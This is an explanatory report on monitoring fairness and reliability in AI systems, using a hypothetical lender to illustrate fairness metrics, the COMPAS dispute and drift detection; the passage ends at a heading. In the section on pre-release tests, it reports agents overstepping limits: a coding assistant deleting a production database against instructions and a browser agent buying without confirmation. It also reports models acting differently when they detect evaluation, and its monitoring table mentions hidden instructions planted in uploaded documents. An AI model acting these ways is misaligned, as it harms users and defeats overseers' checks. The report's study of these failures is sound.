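# Monitoring fairness and reliability in predictive, generative and agentic AI systems

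## What predictive, generative and agentic systems put out, and what it means to monitor them

Monitoring an artificial intelligence (AI) system means measuring it repeatedly while people use it, to see whether it still works as its operator intended and how it treats the people it affects. The practice predates the current wave of AI. US bank examiners, for example, have had guidance on credit scoring models since at least 1997. The older methods suit software that returns a number, where it is fairly clear what counts as a mistake. Many organisations now also run software that writes text or carries out tasks, and somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake in a page of advice or a series of actions in a company's databases before anyone can measure it.

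### Three kinds of output

A predictive system returns a score, a class or a forecast for a case, such as the chance that a borrower repays a loan. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real settings, defines such predictions as typically informing a decision, so the cut-off that an organisation applies to the score needs monitoring as much as the score itself. The system is usually a fixed function s = f(x), where x is the applicant's data and s is the score, so the same data gives the same score until somebody changes the model.

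A generative system returns open-ended content, usually text. For an input x, a language model defines a probability distribution p(y | x) over possible texts, and each answer y is one draw from it. Two customers who type the same question can therefore get different answers, and the operator can infer little from either answer alone about what the next customer will read.

An agentic system, or agent, is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools (such as a database, an email account or a payment system) and changing things outside itself. Its output is a trajectory, the ordered record of its tool calls, what the tools returned and the final result. Each step depends on the results of earlier steps, so a small difference early on can change the rest of the trajectory. Some steps, such as sending an email, are permanent, and running the agent again does not undo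 them.

These labels classify systems by their output, whatever technology they use. A bank could ask a language model for a number between 0 and 100 and use it as a credit score. That would be a predictive system, although the score might differ if the model were run again. An agent often ends with an output much like a class, such as "approve" or "refer". Much of what statisticians know about classifiers applies to that final output, but it is less helpful for the steps that led to it.

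### A lender with three systems

A hypothetical lender makes personal loans and uses one system of each kind. A scoring model fitted to the lender's past loans estimates the chance that an applicant will repay. A chat assistant on the website answers questions about products, fees and how to apply. An agent handles the applications. It gathers payslips and bank statements, checks them, requests the score, and either approves the loan or refers the case to a loan officer.

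For the scoring model, one observation is one application together with its score and the decision that followed. The obvious errors are a loan to someone who defaults and a refusal to someone who would have repaid. The predicted probability can also be wrong, but only a count of outcomes over many people with the same score can show this. If an applicant given a 94% chance of repaying defaults, the score may still have been right, since about 60 of every 1,000 people with that score should default. The lender learns whether a borrower repays only after months or years, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Errors mainly affect the applicants and, through its losses, the lender.

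Each observation of the assistant is a question and its answer, or sometimes a whole conversation. No single answer is the correct one, so an error is anything a competent reader would mark as wrong, such as a false figure for the early-repayment fee, a missing warning or an insulting tone. Staff can check the fee against the price list the same day, but they may never learn whether the advice was good for the customer, particularly if it discouraged her from applying. An answer can also harm people outside the conversation if it describes their group with contempt.

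For the agent, one observation is a whole trajectory, which can reach the right result through wrong steps. For example, the agent might approve a sound application but open another customer's file on the way, or approve it before the income check has come back. These faults are visible in the log immediately, but learning whether the loan was good takes as long as it does for the score. The agent also affects more people, including the customer whose file it opened and the employer who received an email asking to confirm a salary.

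### Fairness and reliability

"Unfair" can mean at least three things here. The first is different treatment, where the system treats someone differently because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which the law or ethics restricts different treatment. The assistant would do this if it offered a loan calculator to customers with male names and a budgeting leaflet to customers with female ones. The second is different results. A scoring model that never receives the applicant's sex may still approve fewer women, for instance because it gives lower scores to people with interrupted work histories. A group gap is the difference between groups in a chosen measure, such as the approval rate, and several competing formulas exist for it. The third is demeaning portrayal, where a text stereotypes or degrades a group. This can happen without any decision about a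 person, and it rarely arises with a system that only returns numbers.

US lending law now separates the first two senses sharply. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule, effective 21 July, under which different results alone do not make a lender liable under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as the law firm Husch Blackwell explains in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The rule does not change the Fair Housing Act or state laws on such results, according to the accounting firm KPMG (2026), so a lender still has legal as well as ethical reasons to measure both.

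Reliability also has parts beyond correct outputs. Drawing on aviation and nuclear engineering, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) identifies four properties that a success rate doesn't measure: consistency (the same behaviour when someone repeats the task), robustness (performance that holds up when a tool fails or a user rephrases a request), predictability (stated confidence that matches actual success) and safety (here meaning only that failures stay within bounded severity). Suppose two agents each handle 80% of loan applications correctly, but one always fails on self-employed applicants while the other fails on a random fifth of cases, different ones each time. The lender can send self-employed applicants to a loan officer and use the first agent for everyone else, but can't write a similar rule for the second. The 80% figure also doesn't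 show whether a typical failure is a misspelt street name or a payment to the wrong account.

A system can be reliable but unfair. Suppose the agent refers every applicant with payslips from a foreign employer to the loan officer, who then approves most of them. The agent acts consistently, staff can predict perfectly what it will do, and few bad loans result. But immigrants wait a week for an approval that other applicants get in minutes.

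The reverse is possible as well. A lender that approved loans by tossing a coin would approve men and women at the same rate, and would do so among good payers too, so it would pass some well-known tests of fairness while being useless as a lender. (Two applicants with identical files would often get opposite answers, which many people would call unfair in its own right. A comparison of group averages does not pick that up.)

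In practice, fairness and reliability tend to overlap, because an average can hide differences in reliability between groups. Suppose the agent reads 95% of bank statements correctly, and a tenth of the statements come from foreign banks. Its accuracy could be 97% on domestic statements and only 77% on foreign ones. An operator who tracks only the overall figure is measuring reliability in a sense, but will miss both the fault and the group it affects.

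### Why tests before release do not settle the matter

The lender will have tested all three systems before deploying them. Such tests are valuable, but *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that developers mostly run them in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce what happens in use.

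One reason is that inputs change. When interest rates rise or the lender starts advertising to students, the applicants may no longer resemble those in the scoring model's training data. Statisticians call such changes drift and distinguish several types. An agent depends on more things that can change. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of ways to validate agents, identifies three things that researchers repeatedly recommend monitoring: the agent's memory and the documents it retrieves, the versions and data formats of its tools, and its environment or workload. If the lender's document store renames a field from "net_income" to "income_net", the scoring model may be unaffected, but the agent may start to refer every applicant. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents' surroundings can change unpredictably even within a single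 session.

Outputs also vary between runs, so a passed test is only limited evidence of reliability. Suppose the assistant misstates the early-repayment fee in 2% of its answers. If testers ask about the fee 50 times, there is about a 36% chance (0.98^50) that they see no mistakes. If 10,000 customers then ask the same question in a month, about 200 will get a wrong figure.

Finally, real use differs from testing. Customers paste in half a contract, or ask about a divorce and a loan in one sentence. Parts of a system that each work alone may also work badly together. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) argues that most agents go into service only partly integrated, and that integration faults outweigh errors on individual tasks. Rao and colleagues also cite research in which language models could detect that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently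 when they are not.

Rabanser and colleagues list three failures of AI systems that their makers had judged capable. The coding assistant of the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. These incidents show that an internal assessment can miss severe failures, but not how common such failures are.

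### Monitoring, audit and NIST AI 800-4

Rao and colleagues define monitoring broadly, as any measurement of a system that is at least partly in operation. For the lender, it is more useful to define monitoring narrowly, as repeated measurement of a system in use, usually by the organisation that runs or supplies it. Every month, the lender's staff might compare repayments with scores, grade a sample of the assistant's answers, and search the agent's logs for skipped checks. An audit is an examination against a stated criterion at a given time, often by an outside party. For example, an accounting firm might spend March establishing whether the lender's approvals meet a written standard on sex discrimination.

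US bank regulators similarly distinguish monitoring from audit. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with other regulators in April 2026, describes ongoing monitoring as evaluating whether a model performs as expected when products, clients or markets change. Internal audit generally leaves that work to others and assesses whether the bank manages its models rigorously. The guidance would cover the lender's scoring model but not its assistant or its agent, because the regulators excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

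In November one of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), gave its examiners a separate framework aimed mainly at those two kinds of system. The OCC (2026) bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure rather than on technical sophistication, so a simple agent that can start payments may pose more risk than an advanced model that only drafts internal text. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no new supervisory expectations for banks. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's current term for AI.

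The NIST report (AI 800-4) covers more than banking. NIST held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal agencies, one for outside experts and a large one for its AI Consortium. The report gives total attendance as over 250, but its counts for the separate events (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. NIST also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted participants' comments and excerpts from the papers into six categories of monitoring. An early draft of the categories drew partly on groupings that three language models had proposed from paper abstracts.

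| Category | What the operator wants to know | What the lender might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Repayment among borrowers in each band of scores |
| Operational | Is the service steady across its infrastructure? | The assistant's response times and outages |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Whether applicants understand why the agent referred them |
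| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Uploaded documents that contain hidden instructions to the agent |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and guidelines? | Whether the agent ran every identity check that the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Debt levels in towns where the lender is active |

Rao and colleagues' main finding is that little about monitoring is settled. They describe best practices, validated methods and common terminology as still nascent. Participants reported that they lacked baselines to compare a system with, thresholds for deciding when to act, and good reference data for judging whether an output was correct. One complained that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Someone asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and the report leaves the question open.

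This is evidence about what practitioners find difficult, and it does not measure how often monitoring catches a fault. It comes from notes of what invited or interested people said and from papers released by June 2025, and most of it concerns generative systems. The participants included people who build, host, use and evaluate AI systems, so at least one of them would probably have known of an established method if there were one.

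Fairness is not one of the six categories, and none of their definitions mentions it. The only question about whether some groups suffer harm disproportionately is listed under large-scale impacts, while anti-discrimination law would presumably fall under compliance. The bibliography does include AI Fairness 360, a software toolkit for detecting bias, but a lender that built its monitoring from the table above could fill in every row without comparing two groups of customers.

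Group comparisons also need information that the lender may not have. Under human factors, participants said it is hard to learn who uses a system without collecting identifying details. An application form contains a name, an address and a date of birth, from which the lender can read or estimate some protected attributes, but a customer who asks about fees in the chat window may reveal none of this information.

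## Fairness metrics for classifiers and what they assume

A lender can measure the gap between groups in a scoring model by comparing approval rates, approval rates among people who would repay, or repayment rates among the people it approved. The size of the gap depends on the comparison, so the same model can look fair on one and unfair on another. A 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use for criminal defendants, made these differences widely known, and the same mathematics applies to loans.

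### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a loan, and 500 people in group A and 300 in group B would repay it. The lender approves everyone whose score is above a cut-off. In both groups, this approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 400 | 240 |
| Would repay, refused | 100 | 60 |
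| Would default, approved | 100 | 140 |
| Would default, refused | 400 | 560 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 38% |
| Approval rate among repayers | 80% | 80% |
| Approval rate among defaulters | 20% | 20% |
| Repaid share of approved loans | 80% | 63% |

In the formulas below, G is the applicant's group, S is the score, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, and D = 1 means the lender approves. P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability that the lender approves an applicant from group A.

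### Five criteria for comparing groups

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal approval rates:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

Demographic parity addresses the complaint "people like me get fewer loans". The example model fails it because it approves 50% of one group and 38% of the other. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to this criterion. A lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as the approval rates matched. It also rules out perfect prediction whenever the groups repay at different rates. In the example, a lender that made no mistakes would approve 500 people from group A and 300 from group B, a wider gap than the flawed model produces.

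Hardt and his co-authors propose equal opportunity instead, which compares only the people who would repay:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

This metric addresses the complaint "I would have paid the money back, and people like me are refused more often". The example passes, with a rate of 80% in both groups. Equalized odds is stricter because it also requires equal approval rates among defaulters (Y = 0). It therefore also detects a lender that approves defaulters more often in one group, which can harm those borrowers because they may lose their savings on a loan they can't repay. The example passes this test too.

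Predictive parity starts from the decision and looks forward to the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

This metric addresses the concern that approved applicants in one group are more likely to repay than those in another. Here 80% of approved loans in group A are repaid but only 63% in group B, so an applicant from group A could argue that the lender takes greater risks on applicants from group B.

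Calibration within groups makes a similar demand of the score itself. For every score s and each group g:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s

In both group A and group B, 70% of people with a score of 0.7 should repay their loans. If the rates differ, a loan officer who knows an applicant's group has a reason to interpret the same score differently. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) use this version in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Chouldechova (2017) uses a weaker version in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, where people with the same score must repay equally often in both groups, but that rate need not match the score.

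A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. Suppose everyone the lender approves scores either 0.9 or 0.6, and both scores are accurate. If group A has 300 people at 0.9 and 100 at 0.6, about 83% of its approved loans are repaid, compared with about 68% for group B if it has 100 people at 0.9 and 300 at 0.6.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. In the worked example it is 38/50, or 0.76. It measures the same thing as demographic parity, but as a ratio. Approval rates of 5% and 3.8% would therefore also give 0.76, even though they differ by only 1.2 percentage points.

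The usual benchmark of 0.8 comes from US guidelines on hiring. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule appears with the same threshold in the 2010 and 2024 editions of the Code of Federal Regulations. It is a rule of thumb, and the result depends on which outcome counts as being selected. In the example, 50% of group A and 62% of group B are refused. The ratio of these refusal rates is 0.81, which seems to pass, but the ratio of the approval rates, 38% to 50%, is 0.76, which fails. Analysts need to watch for this when a model predicts default, because a ratio above 1 is then the bad sign.

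Lenders often use the rule, but it doesn't bind them. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) notes that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not adopt it. The rule's standing in employment law has also weakened. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. A lawyer told SHRM, an association for human resources staff, that the opinion changed neither the statute nor the regulations, and that private plaintiffs could still sue over differences in results between groups. According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, that would rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines. Some audit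 laws use the impact ratio independently of these guidelines.

### Individual and counterfactual fairness

All the measures so far compare averages, so they have nothing to offer an applicant whose complaint is that somebody just like her got the loan. Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2012, requires similar people to receive similar treatment. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives the condition in this form, for any two applicants x and x′:

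Δ(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

Here d measures how different the two applicants are for the purpose of the loan, M(x) is the treatment that x receives, and Δ measures how different the two treatments are. If M(x) is a probability of approval and two applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances may differ by at most 5 percentage points. An ordinary cut-off violates this condition because applicants just above and just below it are almost identical, yet one is certain to get the loan and the other is certain not to. A lender that tossed a coin for every application would satisfy the condition, since every applicant would have a 50% chance.

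Choosing the distance d between people is the hard part. For example, someone has to decide how similar a woman who spent four years out of work raising children is to a man with the same salary and no career gap. That decision already settles much of what the metric was supposed to determine.

Counterfactual fairness, due to Matt Kusner and colleagues, compares an applicant with herself. It requires that she would have had the same chance of approval if she had belonged to the other group:

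P(D(G←A) = 1 | X = x, G = g) = P(D(G←B) = 1 | X = x, G = g)

X is everything in her file, and D(G←B) is the decision she would have received as a member of group B. Her file may change along with her group. If women's careers are interrupted more often because they are women, she would have a fuller work history as a man, and the comparison has to include it. Changing only the name on a form would miss this difference, so the comparison requires a causal model of how sex affects work, income and repayment. People who disagree about that model will disagree about whether the lender is fair.

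Statistics alone can't settle the disagreement. Hardt and colleagues show this with two imaginary scoring systems. One combines an applicant's financial record with her group membership, which looks like profiling. The other uses only income, which happens to differ between the groups. The joint distribution of score, group and outcome is identical in the two cases, so both systems get the same results on demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration. The paper therefore treats such metrics as a way to find possible problems to investigate, never as proof of fairness or unfairness.

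### Why the criteria conflict

The worked example meets equalized odds but fails demographic parity and predictive parity. This is no accident of the numbers.

Let p be the share of a group that would repay (its base rate). Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the approval rate among repayers, and FPR, the false positive rate, the approval rate among defaulters. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the repaid share of approved loans. In a group of N people, the lender approves p × N × TPR repayers and (1 − p) × N × FPR defaulters. The ratio of defaulters to repayers among approved loans is therefore

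(1 − PPV)/PPV = (1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR)

and solving for FPR gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and for group B it is about 0.43 × 0.58 × 0.8 = 0.2. The first factor depends only on the base rate, which the lender does not control. If the base rate differs between groups, at least one other term in the equation must differ too.

Suppose the lender also wants 80% of approved loans in group B to be repaid, while still approving 80% of the group's repayers. The equation gives an FPR of 0.086, so the lender may approve only 60 of the group's 700 defaulters instead of 140. The lender would need a more accurate model for group B, and equalized odds would no longer hold. Total approvals in the group would also fall from 380 to 300, lowering the impact ratio from 0.76 to 0.60. The lender couldn't reach 80% repayment with the FPR still at 20%,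 because it would have to approve 187% of the repayers.

Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ, a classifier with predictive parity at a given cut-off can't have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates (1 − TPR) at that cut-off, though it may equalise one of the two. The formula allows an exception if PPV is 1 in both groups, because FPR is then 0 in both and the TPRs can match as well. For example, a lender that approved 80% of repayers in each group and no defaulters would meet all three criteria, even though it refused a fifth of the good applicants.

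Kleinberg and colleagues prove a related theorem about scores with no cut-off applied. They consider three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, repayers have the same average score in both groups, and defaulters have the same average score in both groups. A scoring method can meet all three only if the two groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, meaning that each applicant's data determine with certainty whether she repays.

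Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to its base rate p. If repayers have an average score of u and defaulters an average score of v in both groups, then p = p × u + (1 − p) × v, which rearranges to p × (1 − u) = (1 − p) × v. When p differs between the groups, this can hold for both only if u = 1 and v = 0, which is perfect prediction.

A second theorem in the same paper shows that a score can approximately meet the three conditions only if prediction is approximately perfect or base rates are approximately equal. The closer the score comes to meeting the conditions, the closer it must be to one of those two cases. Both theorems apply however the scores are produced, so a panel of loan officers faces the same limits as software. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions, for example by giving everyone the same useless score, but they don't guarantee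 fairness.

Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, the gap in approval rates is the difference in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR), here 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. That gap disappears only when TPR equals FPR, which means the lender approves defaulters at the same rate as repayers.

### The COMPAS dispute

Northpointe's COMPAS tool rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Chouldechova reports that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk, and that those who did reoffend were about half as likely as white ones to have been rated low risk. The "positive" outcome here is reoffending,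 so a false positive harms the defendant, whereas in lending the positive outcome is repayment and a false positive is a bad loan.

Northpointe replied that COMPAS had predictive parity, meaning that defendants rated high risk reoffended at similar rates regardless of race. Anthony Flores and colleagues argued that calibration was the right test and found that COMPAS passed it. Calibration matters in practice because a judge needs "high risk" to mean the same thing for every defendant.

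Both sides' figures were correct. Chouldechova reanalysed 6,150 of the defendants and found that COMPAS was roughly calibrated and had predictive parity at cut-offs of 4 and above. But the error rates for Black and white defendants differed across the whole range of cut-offs, including the higher one that some of ProPublica's critics preferred. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so some difference in error rates was unavoidable at any cut-off with predictive parity.

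This explanation does not resolve ProPublica's complaint. If a high rating leads to a longer sentence, the difference in false positive rates means that, among people who would not have reoffended, Black people are punished more on average than white people. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. They were still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, so these factors account for only part of the difference. The theorem shows that some imbalance was unavoidable, but a better instrument might still have reduced it.

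Equalising the false positive rates while keeping predictive parity would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. Chouldechova suggests that relaxing predictive parity may sometimes be better, since even a small departure from it leaves much more room to bring the error rates closer together.

### Choosing which error matters

Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a criterion, and Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. On this view, the lender must judge which mistake is worse, and for whom, in light of the impossibility results. If the main harm is refusing good applicants, equal opportunity is the natural measure. A lender more worried about pushing people into debt would compare approval rates among defaulters. If past discrimination has distorted the repayment records, demographic parity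 becomes more attractive because it doesn't use those records.

The judgement also depends on how the score is used. Some courts use risk scores to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble. A high score then brings a benefit, and the person wronged by an error may be someone who needed help but was rated low risk.

Hardt and colleagues estimated how much profit a hypothetical lender would lose under each fairness metric, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 that covered four racial groups. The lender makes money on borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting.

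| Policy | What it holds equal across groups | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing | 100% |
| Race-blind | The score cut-off | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Approval rate among non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Approval rates among non-defaulters and among defaulters | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Approval rate | 69.8% |

The race-blind policy cost the lender almost nothing, but among applicants who would not have defaulted, Black applicants found it significantly harder to get a loan than others did. Other fields can reveal race even after it is removed from the data. Equalized odds was expensive because the score predicted default less well for some groups, and the lender's decisions for every group had to be as inaccurate as those for the group it predicted worst. The paper describes this as an advantage because the lender bears the cost of poor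 predictions and so has a reason to improve them.

The percentages are only illustrative because they are based on defaults on any of a person's accounts, which are far more common than defaults on a particular new loan. The last three policies also need different cut-offs for different races, which US lending law would generally treat as discrimination.

### Parity by making a group worse off

The lender in the worked example could reach demographic parity by refusing another 120 applicants from group A. Both groups would then have an approval rate of 38% and the impact ratio would be 1.00, but no more applicants from group B would get loans.

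*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses the term "levelling down" for closing a gap between groups by making the better-off group worse off. In its main example, a hospital's system misses more future lung cancers in Black patients than in white patients. The hospital can lower the threshold for flagging Black patients, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. At some point the extra false alarms become unacceptable, and the only way to close the remaining gap is to stop flagging some white patients, whose cancers then go undetected without any benefit to Black patients.

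Software that looks for the most accurate model subject to parity tends to do this. Changing the decisions that a model is least sure about reduces accuracy only slightly, so the software can reach parity with the least loss of accuracy by changing borderline decisions in favor of one group and against the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. In both, parity came partly from worse results for the group that had been ahead. They also cite work on computer vision in which most fairness methods reduced the average detection rate for every group.

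How much this matters depends on what the system distributes. Detecting cancer in one patient takes nothing from another, but when a lender has a fixed budget, an extra loan to group B may mean one fewer for group A. Group A's loss then benefits group B. Mittelstadt and colleagues criticize losses that benefit no one, and they accept parity measures as warning signs. A monitoring report that gives only the gap between groups doesn't show whether one group's loss helped another, so the lender should also publish each group's rate. Mittelstadt and colleagues also propose setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates.

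Corrections can also widen gaps that were small to begin with. Narla applied one Fairlearn method, which adjusts cut-offs after training, to data from lending, criminal justice, education and other fields. It reduced the gap in 9 of 14 cases where approval or selection rates had differed between groups by more than 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where they had differed by less than 5. Four cases are too few for a firm rule. In the five large-gap cases where the method had failed, it succeeded when Narla either excluded very small groups or set the cut-offs on separate data, so faulty measurement may explain many of the failures.

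### What the metrics presuppose

The group formulas assume a fixed set of outcomes, with every case classified as approved or refused and as repaid or defaulted. This simplifies even loan decisions, since approval at 9% interest and approval at 19% both count as D = 1. A lender that offered group B only the 19% loans could pass every test above.

These metrics also assume that each person receives one decision and that each decision is independent of the others. An applicant refused in March who tries again in May appears twice in the data. Ferrara criticises the wider habit of treating people as isolated data points when networks and rankings connect their outcomes. If a lender can make only 500 loans, for instance, approving one applicant means refusing another.

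Most of the criteria require known outcomes, although demographic parity and the impact ratio need only the decisions. In the worked example, we could verify that equal opportunity held only because we specified which applicants would repay. A real lender sees repayments only on the 880 loans it approved. It can use these to calculate the share repaid in each group and check predictive parity, but it can't calculate the approval rate among applicants who would repay without knowing how the 1,120 refused applicants would have behaved.

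Even recorded outcomes may not match what people did. The COMPAS data include only reoffending that the authorities learned of. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending probably did. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the measured base rates and error rates are both wrong.

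Finally, comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to each, which a lender may have to estimate when applicants don't state their race. The groups must also be large enough to compare. With 1,000 applicants in each group, approval rates of 50% and 38% are very unlikely to differ by chance alone. With 50 in each, a gap that large would arise by chance about a fifth of the time. A lender that divides its applicants by race, sex and age together will soon have groups that small.

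## Detecting drift when true outcomes arrive late or never

Banks usually count a customer as having defaulted after three missed payments within 12 months, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023). A lender therefore has to wait a year to check its scoring model's predictions for new borrowers, and it keeps making decisions with the same model during that year.

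When true outcomes are late or missing, operators look for early signs of drift in data they already have. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) review 136 publications and note that changes in a model's inputs and predictions often stand in for missing outcomes. These changes are easy to measure, but they don't necessarily mean that the model has become less accurate.

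### Three kinds of drift

Let X be the data in a loan application and Y the outcome (repayment or default). The table follows the definitions in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025).

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of applications, P(X) | The chance of repayment for a given application | Advertising attracts more students, who repay as often as earlier students with similar files |
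| Label shift | The overall repayment rate, P(Y) | What repayers' files look like, and what defaulters' files look like | A rival lender wins over many of the good payers, so defaulters make up more of the remaining applicants |
| Concept drift | The chance of repayment for a given application | The mix of applications | Rents rise, so people with the same income and debts default more often |

The lender can see covariate shift directly in the applications. Label shift also changes the applications, because defaulters' applications differ on average from repayers', but the lender can work out the new repayment rate from them only by assuming that nothing else has changed. The lender can't detect pure concept drift until people miss payments.

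A change in how the lender records data can look like covariate shift. For example, du Pisanie and colleagues describe a model that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. If a new lender checks everyone's credit for a marketing campaign, every applicant gains an enquiry and looks riskier, although nobody's finances have changed.

### Comparing new applications with old ones

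The population stability index (PSI) is the most widely used measure of drift in credit scoring. To calculate it, the lender sorts applicants into bands, for example by score. If q_j is the share of applicants in band j when the lender built the model, and P_j is the share now, then

PSI = Σ (P_j − q_j) × ln(P_j / q_j)

where the sum runs over all the bands.

| Score | Share when built | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
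|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 25% | 35% | 0.034 |
| 0.60 to 0.75 | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| 0.75 to 0.90 | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Above 0.90 | 25% | 15% | 0.051 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.105 |

A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change, and anything higher as a substantial one. The example is just inside the middle range. But the rule ignores sample size. With 40 new applications, chance alone would produce a PSI this high about a quarter of the time, while with 1,000 it almost never would. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that people use these thresholds without considering how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes.

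The lender can instead calculate a threshold for its own sample size. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a procedure in which a computer draws many random samples from the original shares, each as large as this month's batch, and calculates the PSI of each. The threshold is the PSI that only 5% of these samples exceed. Other measures come with thresholds that account for sample size. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) proposes one such measure, based on Pearson's chi-square test, and Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, derive thresholds for two alternatives to the PSI. An empty band makes the PSI infinite, but one of these alternatives, Jensen-Shannon divergence, still works.

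The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares scores without grouping them into bands. For every possible score, it compares the share of original applicants at or below that score with the share of new ones, and takes the largest difference. In the table, 50% of the original applicants scored below 0.75, compared with 65% now, so the largest difference is at least 15 percentage points. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a largest difference at least this big if the distribution of scores hadn't changed.

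In a large sample, even a trivial change gives a small p-value. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. The p-value is 0.15%, so the test rejects stability, although few lenders would worry about such a change. The researchers suggest also measuring the size of the change, for instance by adding up the smaller of the two shares in each band. This gives an overlap of 85% for the table above.

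Analysts usually apply the PSI and the KS test to one feature at a time. Suppose incomes and loan sizes each have the same distribution as before, but people on low incomes now request the largest loans. Neither feature has changed on its own. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect the new combination because it compares whole applications. It relies on a kernel, a function k that is close to 1 for two very similar applications and close to 0 for two very different ones:

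MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If nothing has changed, an old application resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, so the result is close to zero. To judge whether the result is unusually large, the analyst mixes the old and new applications, splits them at random many times and recalculates it for each split. The test works well only if the kernel suits the data.

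### Watching the errors

Once outcomes arrive, the lender can monitor the model's mistakes directly. Let e_t be 1 if prediction t was wrong and 0 if it was right.

*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, an algorithm that keeps a window of recent results and adjusts its length automatically. ADWIN splits the window at various points and compares the error rates before and after each split. If two rates differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, it signals a change and drops the older results. Otherwise the window keeps growing, which makes the error-rate estimate more precise.

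The Page-Hinkley test keeps a running total of how far the errors exceed their average so far, ē_t, minus a small allowance δ:

m_t = m_(t−1) + e_t − ē_t − δ

While the error rate is steady, the allowance makes this total fall slowly. The test signals a change when the total rises more than a chosen amount above its lowest point.

Both methods can detect concept drift, but the lender would get the results they need about a year late.

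### Why alarms mislead

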